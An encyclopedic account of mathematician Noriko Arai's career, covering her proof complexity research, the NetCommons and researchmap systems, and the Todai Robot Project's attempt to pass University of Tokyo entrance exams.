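# Noriko Arai: career and work

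## From law to mathematical logic

Noriko H. Arai (born 1962) is a Japanese mathematical logician and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. The Japanese public knows her mainly as the director of the Todai Robot Project, which set out in 2011 to build software that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. Earlier she led the teams behind NetCommons, software that many Japanese schools use to build their websites, and researchmap, the national online directory of researchers. Since 2017 she has also headed the Research Institute of Science for Education, a non-profit association that tests how well people understand short factual texts. She came to this work by an unusual route, through a law faculty and then a branch of logic concerned with how long the shortest proof of a statement must be.

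NII, where Arai has worked since 2001, does research and provides services to Japan's universities. The education ministry founded it in April 2000 out of an older centre for scholarly information. According to its overview for the year, *2026 概要* (2026), NII is the only general research institute in Japan devoted to informatics, a field that covers computer science and its overlaps with the humanities, the social sciences and the life sciences. Its staff run SINET, a fast network that connects more than 1,000 universities and research institutions, and CiNii, a search service for Japanese academic literature. The research side has four divisions and sixteen centres.

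### Hitotsubashi and Illinois

Arai disliked mathematics at school. Her marks were not especially bad, but she hated calculation exercises, and hated checking them even more. According to *個性は主張する*, a profile in Hitotsubashi University's magazine, she burned her mathematics textbooks in the back garden after her university entrance exams. She then enrolled in law at Hitotsubashi, where she found that mathematics was compulsory too.

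Kazuo Matsusaka, who taught the course, cared less about the answer than about the reasoning that led to it, and Arai had always enjoyed reasoning. She later attributed her earlier dislike of mathematics to questions that school had left unanswered, such as why anyone studies it and how one formula connects to the next. She joined Matsusaka's seminar, and in her fourth year, still enrolled in law, she left for the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Someone had advised her to try economics, but she preferred mathematics itself to mathematics as a tool. She chose logic because she was interested in the activity of doing mathematics. Illinois had an active group in the foundations of mathematics. She planned to work hard for a year and had no thought of a research career.

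Katsuhiro Uno, later a colleague on the education committee of the Mathematical Society of Japan, met her there in the summer of 1984. He had seen several people take up mathematics because it looked interesting and then drop out once the rigorous theory began. In *新井紀子氏の令和4年度科学技術分野の文部科学大臣表彰科学技術賞受賞に寄せて*, a tribute he wrote when she won a ministerial prize, Uno admits he wondered whether she would do the same. She graduated within the year and went on to the Illinois graduate school on a scholarship.

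### Degrees and posts

The fullest chronology is the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *略歴*, a curriculum vitae that the city published in 2021.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | Degree in mathematics, University of Illinois |
| May 1990 | Master's degree in mathematics, University of Illinois |
| April 1994 | Assistant, Faculty of Information Sciences, Hiroshima City University |
| March 1995 | Law degree, Hitotsubashi University |
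| March 1997 | Doctorate in science, Tokyo Institute of Technology |
| January 2001 | Associate professor, NII |
| April 2002 | Associate professor, Graduate University for Advanced Studies (in parallel with NII) |
| April 2006 | Professor at both institutions |
| February 2008 | Head of NII's Research Center for Community Knowledge |
| July 2017 | Head of the Research Institute of Science for Education |

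She still works at NII in 2026. NII's *Directory of Faculty and Staff* includes her, and the Information and Society Research Division's page lists her as a professor. The Research Center for Community Knowledge still exists, but NII's current overview doesn't name the heads of its centres, so it is less certain that she still runs it.

Other accounts of her career differ from this list. Online biographies have wrongly placed her at Hiroshima University, a different institution from Hiroshima City University, and wrongly said that she joined NII as a full professor. Her entry in KAKEN, the national database of research grants (*新井 紀子*), lists her as an assistant at Hiroshima City University in the 1990s, an associate professor at NII from fiscal year 2000 (which ran to March 2001) and a professor only from 2006.

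Japan's National Diet Library lists Arai's thesis, *On lengths of proofs in propositional calculi*, as a doctoral thesis from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, with the degree granted on 31 March 1997. Its catalogue number has the prefix 乙, which Japanese universities use when a candidate submits a thesis without having gone through their doctoral course. Some profiles instead place her doctorate at Illinois, probably because she took doctoral courses there. One of these profiles, in the company journal Hitachi Hyoron, also lists two visiting posts that her CV omits, at the Fields Institute in Canada and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

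The master's degree is harder to date. According to *個性は主張する*, she finished the master's course in 1987, a year early, and a box at the end of the article lists her as completing the Illinois doctoral course in 1990. Her CV dates the master's degree to 1990. She may have finished the work by 1987 and collected the degree only when she left, but that is a guess. The CV is the stronger record of when she received the degree, since it lists the award of degrees and the article describes finishing courses.

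The date of Arai's law degree is the least certain. According to the article, she returned to Japan in 1990, pregnant, re-enrolled at Hitotsubashi and graduated after her daughter's birth. She then spent some time at home in Nagoya before deciding, as she neared thirty, that she wanted to work as a mathematician. She finished a paper in Hiroshima, where her husband had taken a post, and found her own job there. This account puts the law degree before Hiroshima, while the CV puts it eleven months after, in March 1995. A dated CV is normally better evidence than a magazine interview, but this magazine belongs to the university that granted the degree, and its version differs in the whole order of events. March 1995 is therefore likely but not certain.

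### What proof complexity asks

A propositional formula joins simple statements, each of them true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". It is a tautology if it is true whatever the truth values of those statements, as "p or not p" is. Anyone can test a formula by trying every combination of values, but n variables have 2ⁿ combinations, and at n = 300 that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof should be shorter than this exhaustive check, and proof complexity studies when short proofs exist. Propositional formulas can indirectly describe any finite structure, as Akbar Tabatabai (2025) explains in *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation*, so a claim about a particular network or timetable can be written as one.

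The field's basic definitions come from Cook and Reckhow's *The relative efficiency of propositional proof systems* (1979). They define a proof system as a function f that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time (in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) and whose values are exactly the tautologies. If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A. So only tautologies have proofs, every tautology has one, and checking a proof is quick. The definition does not require proofs to be short. Arai measures a proof's size by the number of symbols in it and its length by the number of lines.

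NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. The question of whether a formula is a tautology belongs to coNP, because a single combination of values that makes the formula false is enough to certify a "no". It is also one of the hardest questions in coNP. If some proof system had a polynomial-size proof for every tautology, those proofs would serve as short certificates for "yes", and NP and coNP would be the same class. The converse also holds. Cook and Reckhow called such a proof system a super system, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

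Whether NP equals coNP is still an open question as of December 2026. A proof that they differ would also show that P differs from NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in the field. In *Bounded Arithmetic vs. Propositional Calculus*, Arai wrote that it was "rather unrealistic to dream" of separating P from NP this way. She thought the lengths of proofs were worth studying anyway, partly because they could shed light on other open problems in complexity.

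In the meantime, logicians can compare one system with another. A system S₁ *simulates* a system S₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every formula with a proof of size s in S₂ has a proof of size at most p(s) in S₁. If an algorithm can also translate the S₂ proofs into S₁ proofs in polynomial time, S₁ *p-simulates* S₂. To show that S₁ does not simulate S₂, logicians look for a family of tautologies that have short proofs in S₂ but whose shortest proofs in S₁ grow faster than any polynomial.

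### A short refutation

Resolution is one of the two systems Arai studied most. It proves a tautology by deriving a contradiction from its negation. The negation has to be written as a list of *clauses* that must all hold at once, where each clause is a set of variables or negated variables joined by "or". The system's only rule is to infer "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x".

For any propositions p and q, either both are true, only p is, only q is, or neither is. The first four lines below are the negation of this tautology.

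1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q
5. p (from 1 and 2)
6. not p (from 3 and 4)
7. the empty clause (from 5 and 6)

The empty clause cannot be true, so the four clauses cannot all be true, and the original statement is a tautology. The refutation has seven lines, three of which are inferences.

The other system is *cut-free LK*, which is the logician Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus, LK, without its cut rule. That rule lets a proof use a lemma, which may have no visible relation to the statement being proved. Gentzen showed how to remove every cut, but the resulting proof can be exponentially longer. Cut-free proofs are attractive for automated theorem proving because they contain only parts of the formula being proved, so a program has far fewer places to search.

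The difference between the two systems is easiest to see by reading the proofs backwards, as a search for values that satisfy all the clauses. Resolution can branch on whether any variable is true or false. Cut-free LK can only take one of the given clauses and branch on which part of it is true. In the example, it could start with "p or q". If p is true, line 3 forces q to be true. If q is true, line 2 forces p to be true. Both branches end with p and q true, which line 4 rules out. A proof in tree form has to repeat this shared ending, while a proof in the form of a directed acyclic graph (DAG) can include it once and link to it from both branches, which can save an enormous amount of space in a long proof.

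Resolution amounts to cut-free LK plus cuts on single variables, so comparing the two systems means measuring how much those cuts shorten proofs. Cook and Reckhow had found an exponential gap for proofs in tree form, but the answer for DAG proofs was unknown when Arai started.

### What Arai proved

The introduction to her thesis has two parts, one on cut elimination and one on automated theorem proving. Two papers she published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 1996 very likely contain much of the thesis's material. In *A Proper Hierarchy of Propositional Sequent Calculi*, she showed that lowering the permitted complexity of cut formulas by just one degree can increase proof size exponentially.

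The other paper is about symmetry. The pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon to a hole, is obvious to people but hard to prove by resolution. The formula contains only n³ + 2n² + n literals (variables or negated variables), yet Armin Haken had proved that every resolution refutation of it needs at least cⁿ different clauses for some constant c above 1, once n is large enough. The refutations are so long because they repeat the same argument for each pigeon. In *Tractability of Cut-free Gentzen Type Propositional Calculus with Permutation Inference*, Arai (1996) added a rule that lets a proof swap the names of variables in a line it has already derived. With that rule, there are polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle and of the statement that n things cannot be divided into groups of k when k does not divide n. She also showed that refutations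 using the rule do not need unrelated formulas, since each has a version built only from parts of the original clauses, whose size is at most roughly the cube of the first refutation's size.

She returned to this kind of system in *No feasible monotone interpolation for simple combinatorial reasoning* (2000), a paper about a method for proving that proofs must be long. The method uses two sets of conditions, A and B, that share some variables z and cannot both hold. For example, A could be "the network z contains k points that are all linked to each other" and B "k − 1 colours are enough to colour z so that linked points differ". For any fixed z, at least one of the two is impossible, and an *interpolant* is a function that picks out an impossible one. As a course at Columbia University defines it, a proof system has feasible interpolation if a circuit can compute such a function at a size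 polynomial in the size of the shortest refutation. In the monotone version, the circuit cannot use NOT gates. Mathematicians can prove that some functions need huge monotone circuits, and in a system with the monotone property, an interpolant that needs a huge circuit implies a long refutation. Arai showed that reasoning with permutations lacks this property. The system may still need long proofs for some formulas, but proving that will require another method.

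The best known translation from resolution to cut-free LK for DAG proofs turned a refutation of size n into one of size about 2ⁿ, and many people thought nothing better was possible. In *Cut-free LK Quasi-Polynomially Simulates Resolution*, Arai (1998) reduced this to n^(2 + 3 log n). For n = 1,000, that is roughly 10⁹⁶ instead of 10³⁰¹. The new bound is still too large to be useful in practice, but it grows quasi-polynomially instead of exponentially.

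The argument starts from a proof with n cuts. One can remove each cut by pushing the subproof on its right into the one on its left, or the other way round, so there are 2ⁿ possible strategies. A bad strategy leaves many slightly different copies of the same lines. Arai defined a strategy's influence, k, as the largest number of literals it affects in any one line. She showed that the converted proof has at most n^(1 + 2k) different lines, and that some strategy always keeps k to at most log n.

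That general bound deserves some caution, because the main theorem she published in 2000, in *Relative efficiency of propositional proof systems: resolution vs. cut-free LK*, was narrower, though stronger within its range. It states that cut-free LK simulates resolution with only polynomial growth on formulas in which no clause has more than k literals. A corollary states that regular resolution, which may not resolve on the same variable twice along any path, does not polynomially simulate cut-free LK. The narrower theorem is also the one that later work credits to her. Papamakarios (2021), in *A super-polynomial separation between resolution and cut-free sequent calculus*, cites it for k up to the order of log n and treats the general question of polynomial simulation as unresolved at that point.

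Papamakarios then answered part of it, showing that the answer depends on how the clauses are bracketed. If a clause counts as one long "or", some formulas need super-polynomially larger proofs in cut-free LK than in resolution. Writing the same clauses as nested two-part "or"s, in a suitable order, shrinks the cut-free proofs to linear size.

Arai had already made that point herself, with Toniann Pitassi and Alasdair Urquhart of the University of Toronto. They studied analytic tableaux, the branching method taught in many introductory logic courses, which is in effect cut-free proof in tree form. Cook and Reckhow's exponential gap was in dispute by then; in 1998 Fabio Massacci had published a paper whose title began "Cook and Reckhow are wrong". In *The complexity of analytic tableaux*, Arai, Pitassi and Urquhart (2006) compared three versions of the method with one another and with resolution.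 They found that tableaux can simulate tree resolution with quasi-polynomial growth, and they proved a lower bound that matches it to within a polynomial. Papamakarios explains that Cook and Reckhow's gap still holds when each clause is a single long "or" or when the order of the brackets is fixed in advance.

The three had presented the work at a conference in 2001, and it is the last paper on proof length listed on *Noriko H. Arai*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp. Her research grants changed direction even sooner. Her last grant on the complexity of proofs ended in 2003, and the next, from 2004, funded a system that helps people share information online.

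## NetCommons and researchmap

### A class for mothers

NetCommons, the system funded by Arai's 2004 grant, grew out of an online arithmetic class. According to *個性は主張する*, she started this "arithmetic classroom for mothers" in October 2000, three months before she joined NII. In NII Today's *Get Exited by "NetCommons"* (2008), she recalled running a bulletin board on a members-only site used mostly by working mothers, which must be the same class. She posted problems and the members worked them out together. She managed the board and answered all the questions herself, which was too much for one person, so she began looking for a way to connect people who wanted to learn with people who wanted to teach.

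Her next attempt was the "e-classroom", a site for middle and high school students. Teachers set problems in each course and the students discussed them in writing. Arai valued the writing because she thought children reason more logically when they know that others will read their work. The discussions led to three books, two on mathematics and one on economics. In *新井紀子さんの《ナイスステップな研究者》受賞に寄せて*, a tribute to Arai, Tetsujiro Kamei, an editor who worked with her at a Japanese mathematics association, wrote that both the teachers and the students seemed to be having a very good time. He was judging from the books and had not seen the classes.

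The e-classroom was only for lessons. Teachers who wanted to discuss a problem before setting it needed a staff room that students could not enter. Arai wanted one system in which any group could open its own room and decide who could enter, and NetCommons was designed around that idea.

### What a school can do with it

NetCommons is a content management system that lets people edit a website in their browser instead of writing code. NII began developing it in 2001 and started large trials with universities and non-profit organisations in 2003. On 8 August 2005, NII released it free of charge under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program.

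*Making creative use of the Internet* (2005), Arai's slides for the press, describes the three levels of a NetCommons site. The top page is public, group rooms are visible only to their members, and each user has a private room with a diary, a calendar and file storage. An administrator fills the rooms with ready-made modules, such as a bulletin board, a shared calendar, a questionnaire, a quiz that marks multiple-choice answers, or a box for submitting reports. The calendar shows each person only the entries meant for them, so a teacher can see staff meetings, class events and private appointments on one page, while a parent sees only the public events.

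Arai said a beginner could make a simple site in fifteen minutes. *情報共有基盤システムNetCommonsの活用に関する研究*, by the education centre in Fukushima prefecture, similarly says that anyone who can use a word processor and a digital camera can post to the school's site. But someone still had to install NetCommons on a web server with a database and keep it running, and many schools had nobody who could.

The schools described in NII Today used NetCommons for everyday tasks. Takefunishi Elementary School in Echizen, with 435 pupils, updated its site every school day and got at least 300 hits a day. On uneventful days, staff wrote about how good the rice seasoning at lunch had been, which gave parents and children something to talk about. They also sent families urgent e-mails, for example about whether school would open during a typhoon. At Higashi-Katsushika High School in Chiba, where the annual activity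 plan was still a photocopied handwritten document in 2000, teachers posted announcements on an internal blog to shorten the morning staff meeting.

After the tsunami of March 2011, schools also needed a way to reach families in an emergency. Researchers at Iwate prefecture's education centre studied NetCommons for this purpose in fiscal 2012. They listed the events that should trigger a message, from tsunami warnings and strong earthquakes to flu closures and suspicious strangers. They also separated messages that only inform families from those that ask them to confirm they are safe.

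### How widely schools used it

In August 2007 Arai knew of more than 1,000 educational institutions that had adopted NetCommons. Her university's magazine later reported 1,500 primary and middle schools, and over 10,000 downloads since 2005. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a program several times and never install it. The figure for schools is better supported, because Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) also reported about 1,500 schools, and more than 2,000 organisations in all, in *科学技術への顕著な貢献 2008* in December 2008. NII's flyer for its 2019 user conference, *NetCommonsユーザカンファレンス2019*, gave a total of about 5,000 organisations.

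Education boards drove much of this growth. Japanese teachers regularly move between schools, and if every school in a prefecture uses the same system, they don't have to learn a new one each time. Tottori, Saitama and Yamagata had formally decided to adopt NetCommons by early 2008. NII could not support so many users by itself, so in June 2007 members of the project set up a non-profit, CommonsNet, to run training and pass on technical knowledge to local companies.

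Most schools, however, used only a small part of the software. Arai had combined four functions in it: a school website, groupware for staff, support for lessons, and a private online desktop. In her *2010 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on a grant for school computing, she wrote that a preliminary survey had found very few institutions using all four. Schools that had adopted it as a website or as groupware used it only for that purpose. This was a serious shortcoming in a system meant to replace several others, and she made finding the cause part of the project. She reported in *A One-stop System for Informatization Support of Primary and Secondary Schools* that the same grant, which ran until March 2015, paid for version 3.0.

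In 2019 NII began offering the software to schools through edumap, a hosted service that was built on NetCommons 3 and officially opened on 27 August. In its flyer, NII announced the end of the time when users installed and maintained open-source programs on their own servers.

This looks like a partial reversal. In 2008 Arai had named control of data as the main difference between NetCommons and Google's services. Google stored users' data in its own databases, while a school with NetCommons managed its own. But she said in the same interview that schools would struggle to run their own servers, and that she wanted to free people from depending on them. The hosted service meant schools no longer had to run servers, but it gave them less control over their data. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the downloadable version in 2026, since the 2019 announcement is the latest firm evidence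 of NII's plans for it.

### A hundred application forms

Arai's other large system, researchmap, was for researchers. Uno gives the fullest account of its origins in his tribute to her, which he wrote after speaking to her again. He is a friend congratulating her, so his praise is weak evidence, but he is a useful source on her aims.

By the late 2000s, young researchers in Japan commonly applied for close to 100 posts before they found one. Many institutions wanted publication lists in their own format, so applicants spent a lot of time copying the same information from one form to another. Each university also built its own staff directory, which staff had to fill in by hand, and Uno recalls that most entries were almost empty. Arai wanted researchers to enter the information once and reuse it everywhere.

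Her team very likely launched researchmap in 2009. Arai's own announcement of the service, *Welcome to the world of Science2.0*, dates from that year, and Uno's account also puts the launch in 2009. *Designing Researchmap* (Arai, Masukawa and Miyashita, 2023) gives the launch date as 2008. It cites an article that it also dates to 2008, but KAKEN lists an article with the same title and authors under 2010.

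The first version of researchmap resembled NetCommons. Each researcher had a public page, a private room and access to shared communities. The public page could include a blog, and Uno enjoyed reading other people's. Over time the list of publications became the most important part.

### From profile to grant application

A researcher starts by creating a profile with their name, post, education and research interests. They also enter the different ways their name appears in print. This matters more in Japan than in most countries because a Japanese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, such as "Matsuda" and "Matuda".

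Researchers then import their publications. At the launch, they could search outside databases such as PubMed, for medicine, and dblp, for computer science, and select their own papers. The choice is now much wider. *研究者の負担軽減に向けたPID活用事例*, by Arisa Kogusuri (2026) of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), lists sources including CiNii, KAKEN and ORCID, an international register that gives each researcher a permanent number. Researchers can also enter a paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, and researchmap fetches the other details from Crossref, one of the agencies that register DOIs. They still have to add awards, media coverage and other information that the databases don't hold by hand.

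Since 2013, universities have been able to draw data automatically from researchmap to build their own directories at no extra cost. Komura and Atsumi's *Research information management using researchmap and ORCID in Kyoto University* (2021), for example, describes how the university imports publications from researchmap into its staff database. A website on women researchers in Japan also used the data and, according to the Gender Summit's *GS10 Speakers*, needed no separate maintenance.

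Researchers had a stronger reason to keep their profiles up to date after JST and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the country's two main funding agencies, announced that they would use researchmap data when reviewing grant applications. Researchers also have to enter their papers in e-Rad, the online system for grant applications and reports. They can type them in by hand, which Kogusuri calls very hard work, upload a spreadsheet that they have to prepare again each time, or just select them from researchmap. Re-entering the same papers for grant forms is similar to the problem Arai started with, which was about job applications.

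### Teaching the system who wrote what

Importing still left researchers with a lot of work, and many never finished their lists. Arai also wanted to use the data to study science policy, such as which kinds of grant produce good results, but incomplete lists were of little use for that. Her team therefore used the existing profiles to train three AI systems. The first recognises when two records describe the same paper, mainly by comparing their years and titles. The second distinguishes authors with the same name by their co-authors, affiliations and fields. The third suggests papers that a researcher may have written.

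In the first tests of the suggestions, the team trained the system on three quarters of researchmap's 2018 data and tried it on the rest. Average precision, the share of the system's matches that were correct, was 0.946. Average recall, the share of the true matches that it found, was 0.845. The team also reports a combined score, F1, of 0.945, but the usual formula gives about 0.89 for those averages, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

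A harder test used 100 randomly chosen papers by Japanese authors from Scopus, a commercial database. Precision remained high at 0.953, but recall fell to 0.788, meaning the system missed about a fifth of the true matches. Arai and colleagues attributed this mainly to gaps in the profiles. The system learns a researcher's habits from past papers, so it has little data to work with when the researcher has entered hardly any.

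They decided against full automation and redesigned the site so that researchers would correct the system as they used it. In the new version, released in 2020, people who log in first see a list of likely co-authors and confirm the right ones. The system then suggests papers. Co-authors come first because their names were among the best clues to who wrote a paper, and confirming a few can rule out many papers by other people who share the researcher's name.

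With this feedback, recall on Scopus data rose to 0.918 and precision to 0.971. The F1 score rose from 0.863 to 0.944, and both figures do match the formula. The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the first test was small and the team doesn't say how many papers it used in the second. Most of the remaining errors involved researchers whom the feedback cannot help because they had registered no papers, had no co-authors or had not logged in since the AI's introduction.

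The number of publications on researchmap also jumped between 2019 and 2020, and the site later passed 20 million research outputs. The team thinks the AI probably caused the jump. Pressure from funders may have contributed.

### The merger and the users

JST already had its own directory, ReaD. In November 2011 ReaD and researchmap merged into a single service, "ReaD&Researchmap", as Arai and a co-author explained in *Development of a platform for recycle-based research information and resources* (2011). NII let JST use its copyright in researchmap without charge, and JST now runs the service. The name later reverted to researchmap. Uno thought this only natural, since he had found ReaD inconvenient and short of information.

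Arai told Uno that researchmap gained 1,000 users in its first year and 10,000 by its second. It had 330,000 in 2022, and JST put the number at more than 400,000 in June 2026. Much of the early jump probably came from absorbing ReaD rather than from people choosing to sign up. Still, the total is very high for Japan, where the education ministry's estimates of the number of researchers range from 300,000 to 500,000, according to Arai and colleagues.

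The National Institute of Japanese Literature warns in its guide to research resources that researchmap sometimes contains duplicate and outdated information. The guide is undated, so the warning may predate the 2020 redesign. The matching system can reduce duplicates, but outdated profiles are harder to fix because they often belong to people who no longer log in.

### Three awards

Arai has received three national awards for these systems, and only the last was for researchmap. The first came on 25 December 2008, when NISTEP named her one of its twelve "Nice Step" researchers for that year. It recognised her for giving NetCommons away, spreading new teaching methods through it, and writing introductory mathematics books for people who dislike the subject.

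In 2010 she won the science minister's prize in the public understanding of science category. The ministry's list of winners, *平成22年度科学技術分野の文部科学大臣表彰*, describes the achievement as promoting information technology in schools and education through NetCommons. She shared the prize with Ryuji Masukawa, who had supervised the development of NetCommons 2.0 and later worked on researchmap's AI.

The 2022 prize also came from the science minister, but in the category for promoting science and technology. It was for making researchers' records easier to manage. Arai shared it with a colleague at NII and Hiroshi Miyashita, an engineer at the company Uniadex who had also worked on the Todai Robot Project. Uno doesn't name the colleague, but it was probably Masukawa, the second author of the 2023 paper.

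## The Todai Robot Project

In April 2011, Arai launched the Todai Robot Project, which made her famous. According to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), its goals were to achieve a high score on the Center Test by 2016 and pass the entrance exam for the University of Tokyo, or Todai, in 2021.

Applicants to Todai sit exams in two stages. The first was the Center Test, a nationwide multiple-choice exam, until the similar Common Test replaced it in 2021. Todai then sets its own papers, which require written answers. A mock Todai world history paper from 2016, for example, required an essay of up to 540 characters, some shorter passages and some one-word answers. Science applicants get six mathematics problems worth 20 points each, and markers can give points for the working.

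The system, which the team nicknamed "Torobo-kun", was a collection of separate programs for different subjects. The team eventually made a robot arm that wrote answers on paper, but the project did not set out to build a robot that could walk into the exam hall.

### Why an exam

Arai wanted to reunite AI research, which since the 1980s had split into specialities that had little to do with one another. She told NII Today that researchers should recombine them every thirty years or so, find out what the technology of the time could do, and leave the rest for the next attempt. An entrance exam suited this plan because answering a question takes several technologies at once. The exam also produces a score that researchers can compare with people's, and NII hoped the results would help show which kinds of human work AI might take over.

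Yusuke Miyao, one of her two deputies, explained why they had chosen this exam and not an easier one. Beating a professional at shogi (Japanese chess) is far harder for a person than getting into Todai, but it was easier for a computer because the rules of shogi are precise. A primary school test would have been too hard for a computer because it relies on common sense. Miyao gave the example of a factory that builds three cars a day and needs to build twelve. In 2013, computers could calculate integrals much more easily than they could work out from that sentence which number to divide by the other.

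Arai also justified the project by arguing that the accuracy of machine learning grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that Japanese universities could not collect data on the necessary scale. Twenty years of past exam papers is a small dataset, so her teams would have to find methods that worked with little data. She called this a "risk hedge project" because most AI research relied on large datasets.

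Arai directed the project as an open collaboration. Universities and companies entered the subjects that suited their own research, and the best team's score in each subject counted as Torobo-kun's. According to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), the mathematics team included Nagoya University, the research laboratory of the computer company Fujitsu, and NII itself. The telecoms company NTT and five universities worked on English, the IT company Nihon Unisys worked on multiple-choice world history, and Shizuoka University worked on Japanese history. Arai also co-wrote several papers on the mathematics program, the part of the project closest to her training in logic.

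### From Japanese to algebra

In the early 20th century David Hilbert proposed putting all of mathematics into a formal system, which raised the possibility that a machine could do it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled that out in general. In *Mathematics by machine* (2014), Arai and her co-authors asked whether a machine could still do "mundane mathematics", the kind in entrance exams.

Their program translated a problem from Japanese into logic, rewrote the logic as algebra, and solved the algebra. Arai's slides *数理的演繹をめざす言葉の理解* show these steps for a very easy problem. In the formulas, ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and".

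1. **Text:** Find the length of a side of a square with area 1.
2. **Logic:** Find t such that ∃S ∃s (S is a square ∧ S has area 1 ∧ s is a side of S ∧ s has length t).
3. **Algebra:** Find t such that ∃A (A = t² ∧ A = 1 ∧ t > 0).
4. **Answer:** t = 1.

The program translates the text into logic by looking up each word in a dictionary that pairs it with a piece of a formula, then using a grammar to join the pieces. It then translates the logic into algebra using a database of mathematical facts, in this case that the area of a square is the square of its side length.

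The last step relies on *quantifier elimination*, a method for turning a formula that contains ∃ ("there is") into an equivalent one without it. Suppose a problem asks for which values of a the circle x² + y² = 1 and the line y = x + a share a point. The formula ∃x ∃y (x² + y² = 1 ∧ y = x + a) describes those values correctly, but it only restates the question and would earn a student no marks. Substituting for y gives ∃x (2x² + 2ax + a² − 1 = 0). A quadratic equation has a real solution exactly when its discriminant is not negative, so this is equivalent to 8 − 4a² ≥ 0, or −√2 ≤ a ≤ √2, which answers the question without ∃.

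Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that this is always possible for formulas built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. But the computation required by the most practical algorithm grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and Arai said it could handle only four or five in practice. Clumsy translations therefore took much more computation. *Experience with Heuristics, Benchmarks & Standards for Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2016), a survey of test problems for such algorithms, notes that formulas derived automatically from the exam text were far more complex than the ones people wrote for the same questions. The method also doesn't cover sequences, statistics or most problems with trigonometric functions. Fujitsu (2015) explained that the team added a separate solver for sequences and statistics, which applied standard formulas much as a student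 would.

Translation was the hardest part. *Semantic Parsing of Pre-university Math Problems* (Matsuzaki, Ito and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "If a² − 4 = 0, then x² + ax + 1 = 0 has a real solution". The first equation is a statement about a, while the second is an object that can have solutions, and only the surrounding words show which is which. The program therefore kept several readings of each expression and rejected those that did not fit the rest of the problem. Its dictionary had 54,902 entries for 8,316 word forms because even common particles needed many entries.

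The team tested the program on 220 problems from past exams at seven leading universities, choosing only problems that quantifier elimination could in principle handle. It solved 78% of them when people had translated the problems into logic by hand, but only 11% when it had to start from the text. In 69% of cases it failed to parse at least one sentence, which was enough to prevent it from solving the problem.

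### History and English

Arai liked to contrast this approach with a phone that recommends a good Italian restaurant nearby. The phone picks out keywords, adds the user's location and ranks the search results, all without representing what the question means. She then used a passage from Natsume Sōseki's novel *I Am a Cat*, in which a cat called Mikeko describes her owner's family. The owner is the daughter of a nephew of the mother-in-law of the younger sister of the secretary to a noblewoman, Tenshō-in. The owner is therefore not related to Tenshō-in, but matching keywords in the passage doesn't give that answer.

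A typical multiple-choice history question on the Center Test asks which of several statements is true, and a textbook usually contains the relevant fact in other words. The main technique for these questions was *textual entailment*, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a textbook dates the effective start of the Kamakura shogunate to 1185, a program has to recognise that the shogunate began in Japan in the 12th century. That takes some knowledge of dates, synonyms and geography.

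IBM researchers tried another method with Watson, which had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They assumed that a keyword in the statement might be wrong and used Watson to find the word that would make the statement true. Nihon Unisys combined entailment with question answering. In an interview with the Government of Japan (2016), Arai partly attributed the good results in world history to several thousand examples of common sense that the team had fed into the system, such as the fact that people cannot do anything after they die.

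The English team scored possible answers by how natural they were. In one conversation question, a man says that his father will have surgery next week, and the candidate has to choose the reply. NTT's program estimated whether each reply suited the speakers' intentions and whether its emotional tone fit the conversation, then chose the reply with the highest score. A program can learn, without knowing anything about surgery, that "I'm relieved" is a bad reply to bad news.

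### Four years of mock exams

From 2013, the teams tested Torobo-kun every year on mock exams, which Japanese cram schools and education companies set for students preparing for the real ones. The table gives its deviation scores, where 50 is average. The figures come from NII's poster on the 2014 results, its 2016 announcement and a separate announcement on mathematics, *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016).

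| Year | Mock Center Test, overall | Mock Todai maths, sciences | Mock Todai maths, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 45.1 (Yoyogi Seminar) | 61.2 (Yoyogi Seminar) | 59.4 (Yoyogi Seminar) |
| 2014 | 47.3 (Yoyogi Seminar) | 55.7 (Yoyogi Seminar) | 54.1 (Yoyogi Seminar) |
| 2015 | 57.8 (Benesse) | 44.3 (Sundai) | 59.2 (Sundai) |
| 2016 | 57.1 (Benesse) | 76.2 (Yoyogi Seminar) | 68.1 (Yoyogi Seminar) |

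The big rise in the mock Center Test score came in the year the project switched from Yoyogi Seminar's test to Benesse's. A deviation score depends on who else takes the test, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from better software.

In 2016 Torobo-kun scored 525 out of 950 on the mock Center Test, against an average of 454.8. Its best subject was world history, with a deviation score of 66.3, and its worst was English listening, with 36.2. People translated the physics questions into a formal language by hand and corrected parts of the translation in mathematics. Without the corrections, Torobo-kun would have scored 43 on each of the two mathematics papers instead of 70 and 59, and its total would have been 482, still above average.

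The 76.2 on the mock Todai mathematics paper was the project's best result, achieved without human help. The program solved four of the six problems completely and scored 80 out of 120, while students averaged 30.8. But with only six problems, the result depends heavily on which topics come up. A year earlier the same team had managed 44.3, and even that was calculated by assuming full marks for the working wherever the final answer was right. The program solved only 11% of the past problems in the 2017 paper, so it was probably lucky with the topics in the 2016 exam, although the software had also improved.

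World history was much harder for Torobo-kun when it required writing. On the 2016 mock Todai paper, it scored only 16 points out of 60, including 3 out of 20 for the long essay. This was still above average, with a deviation score of 51.8, because the students averaged 14.5.

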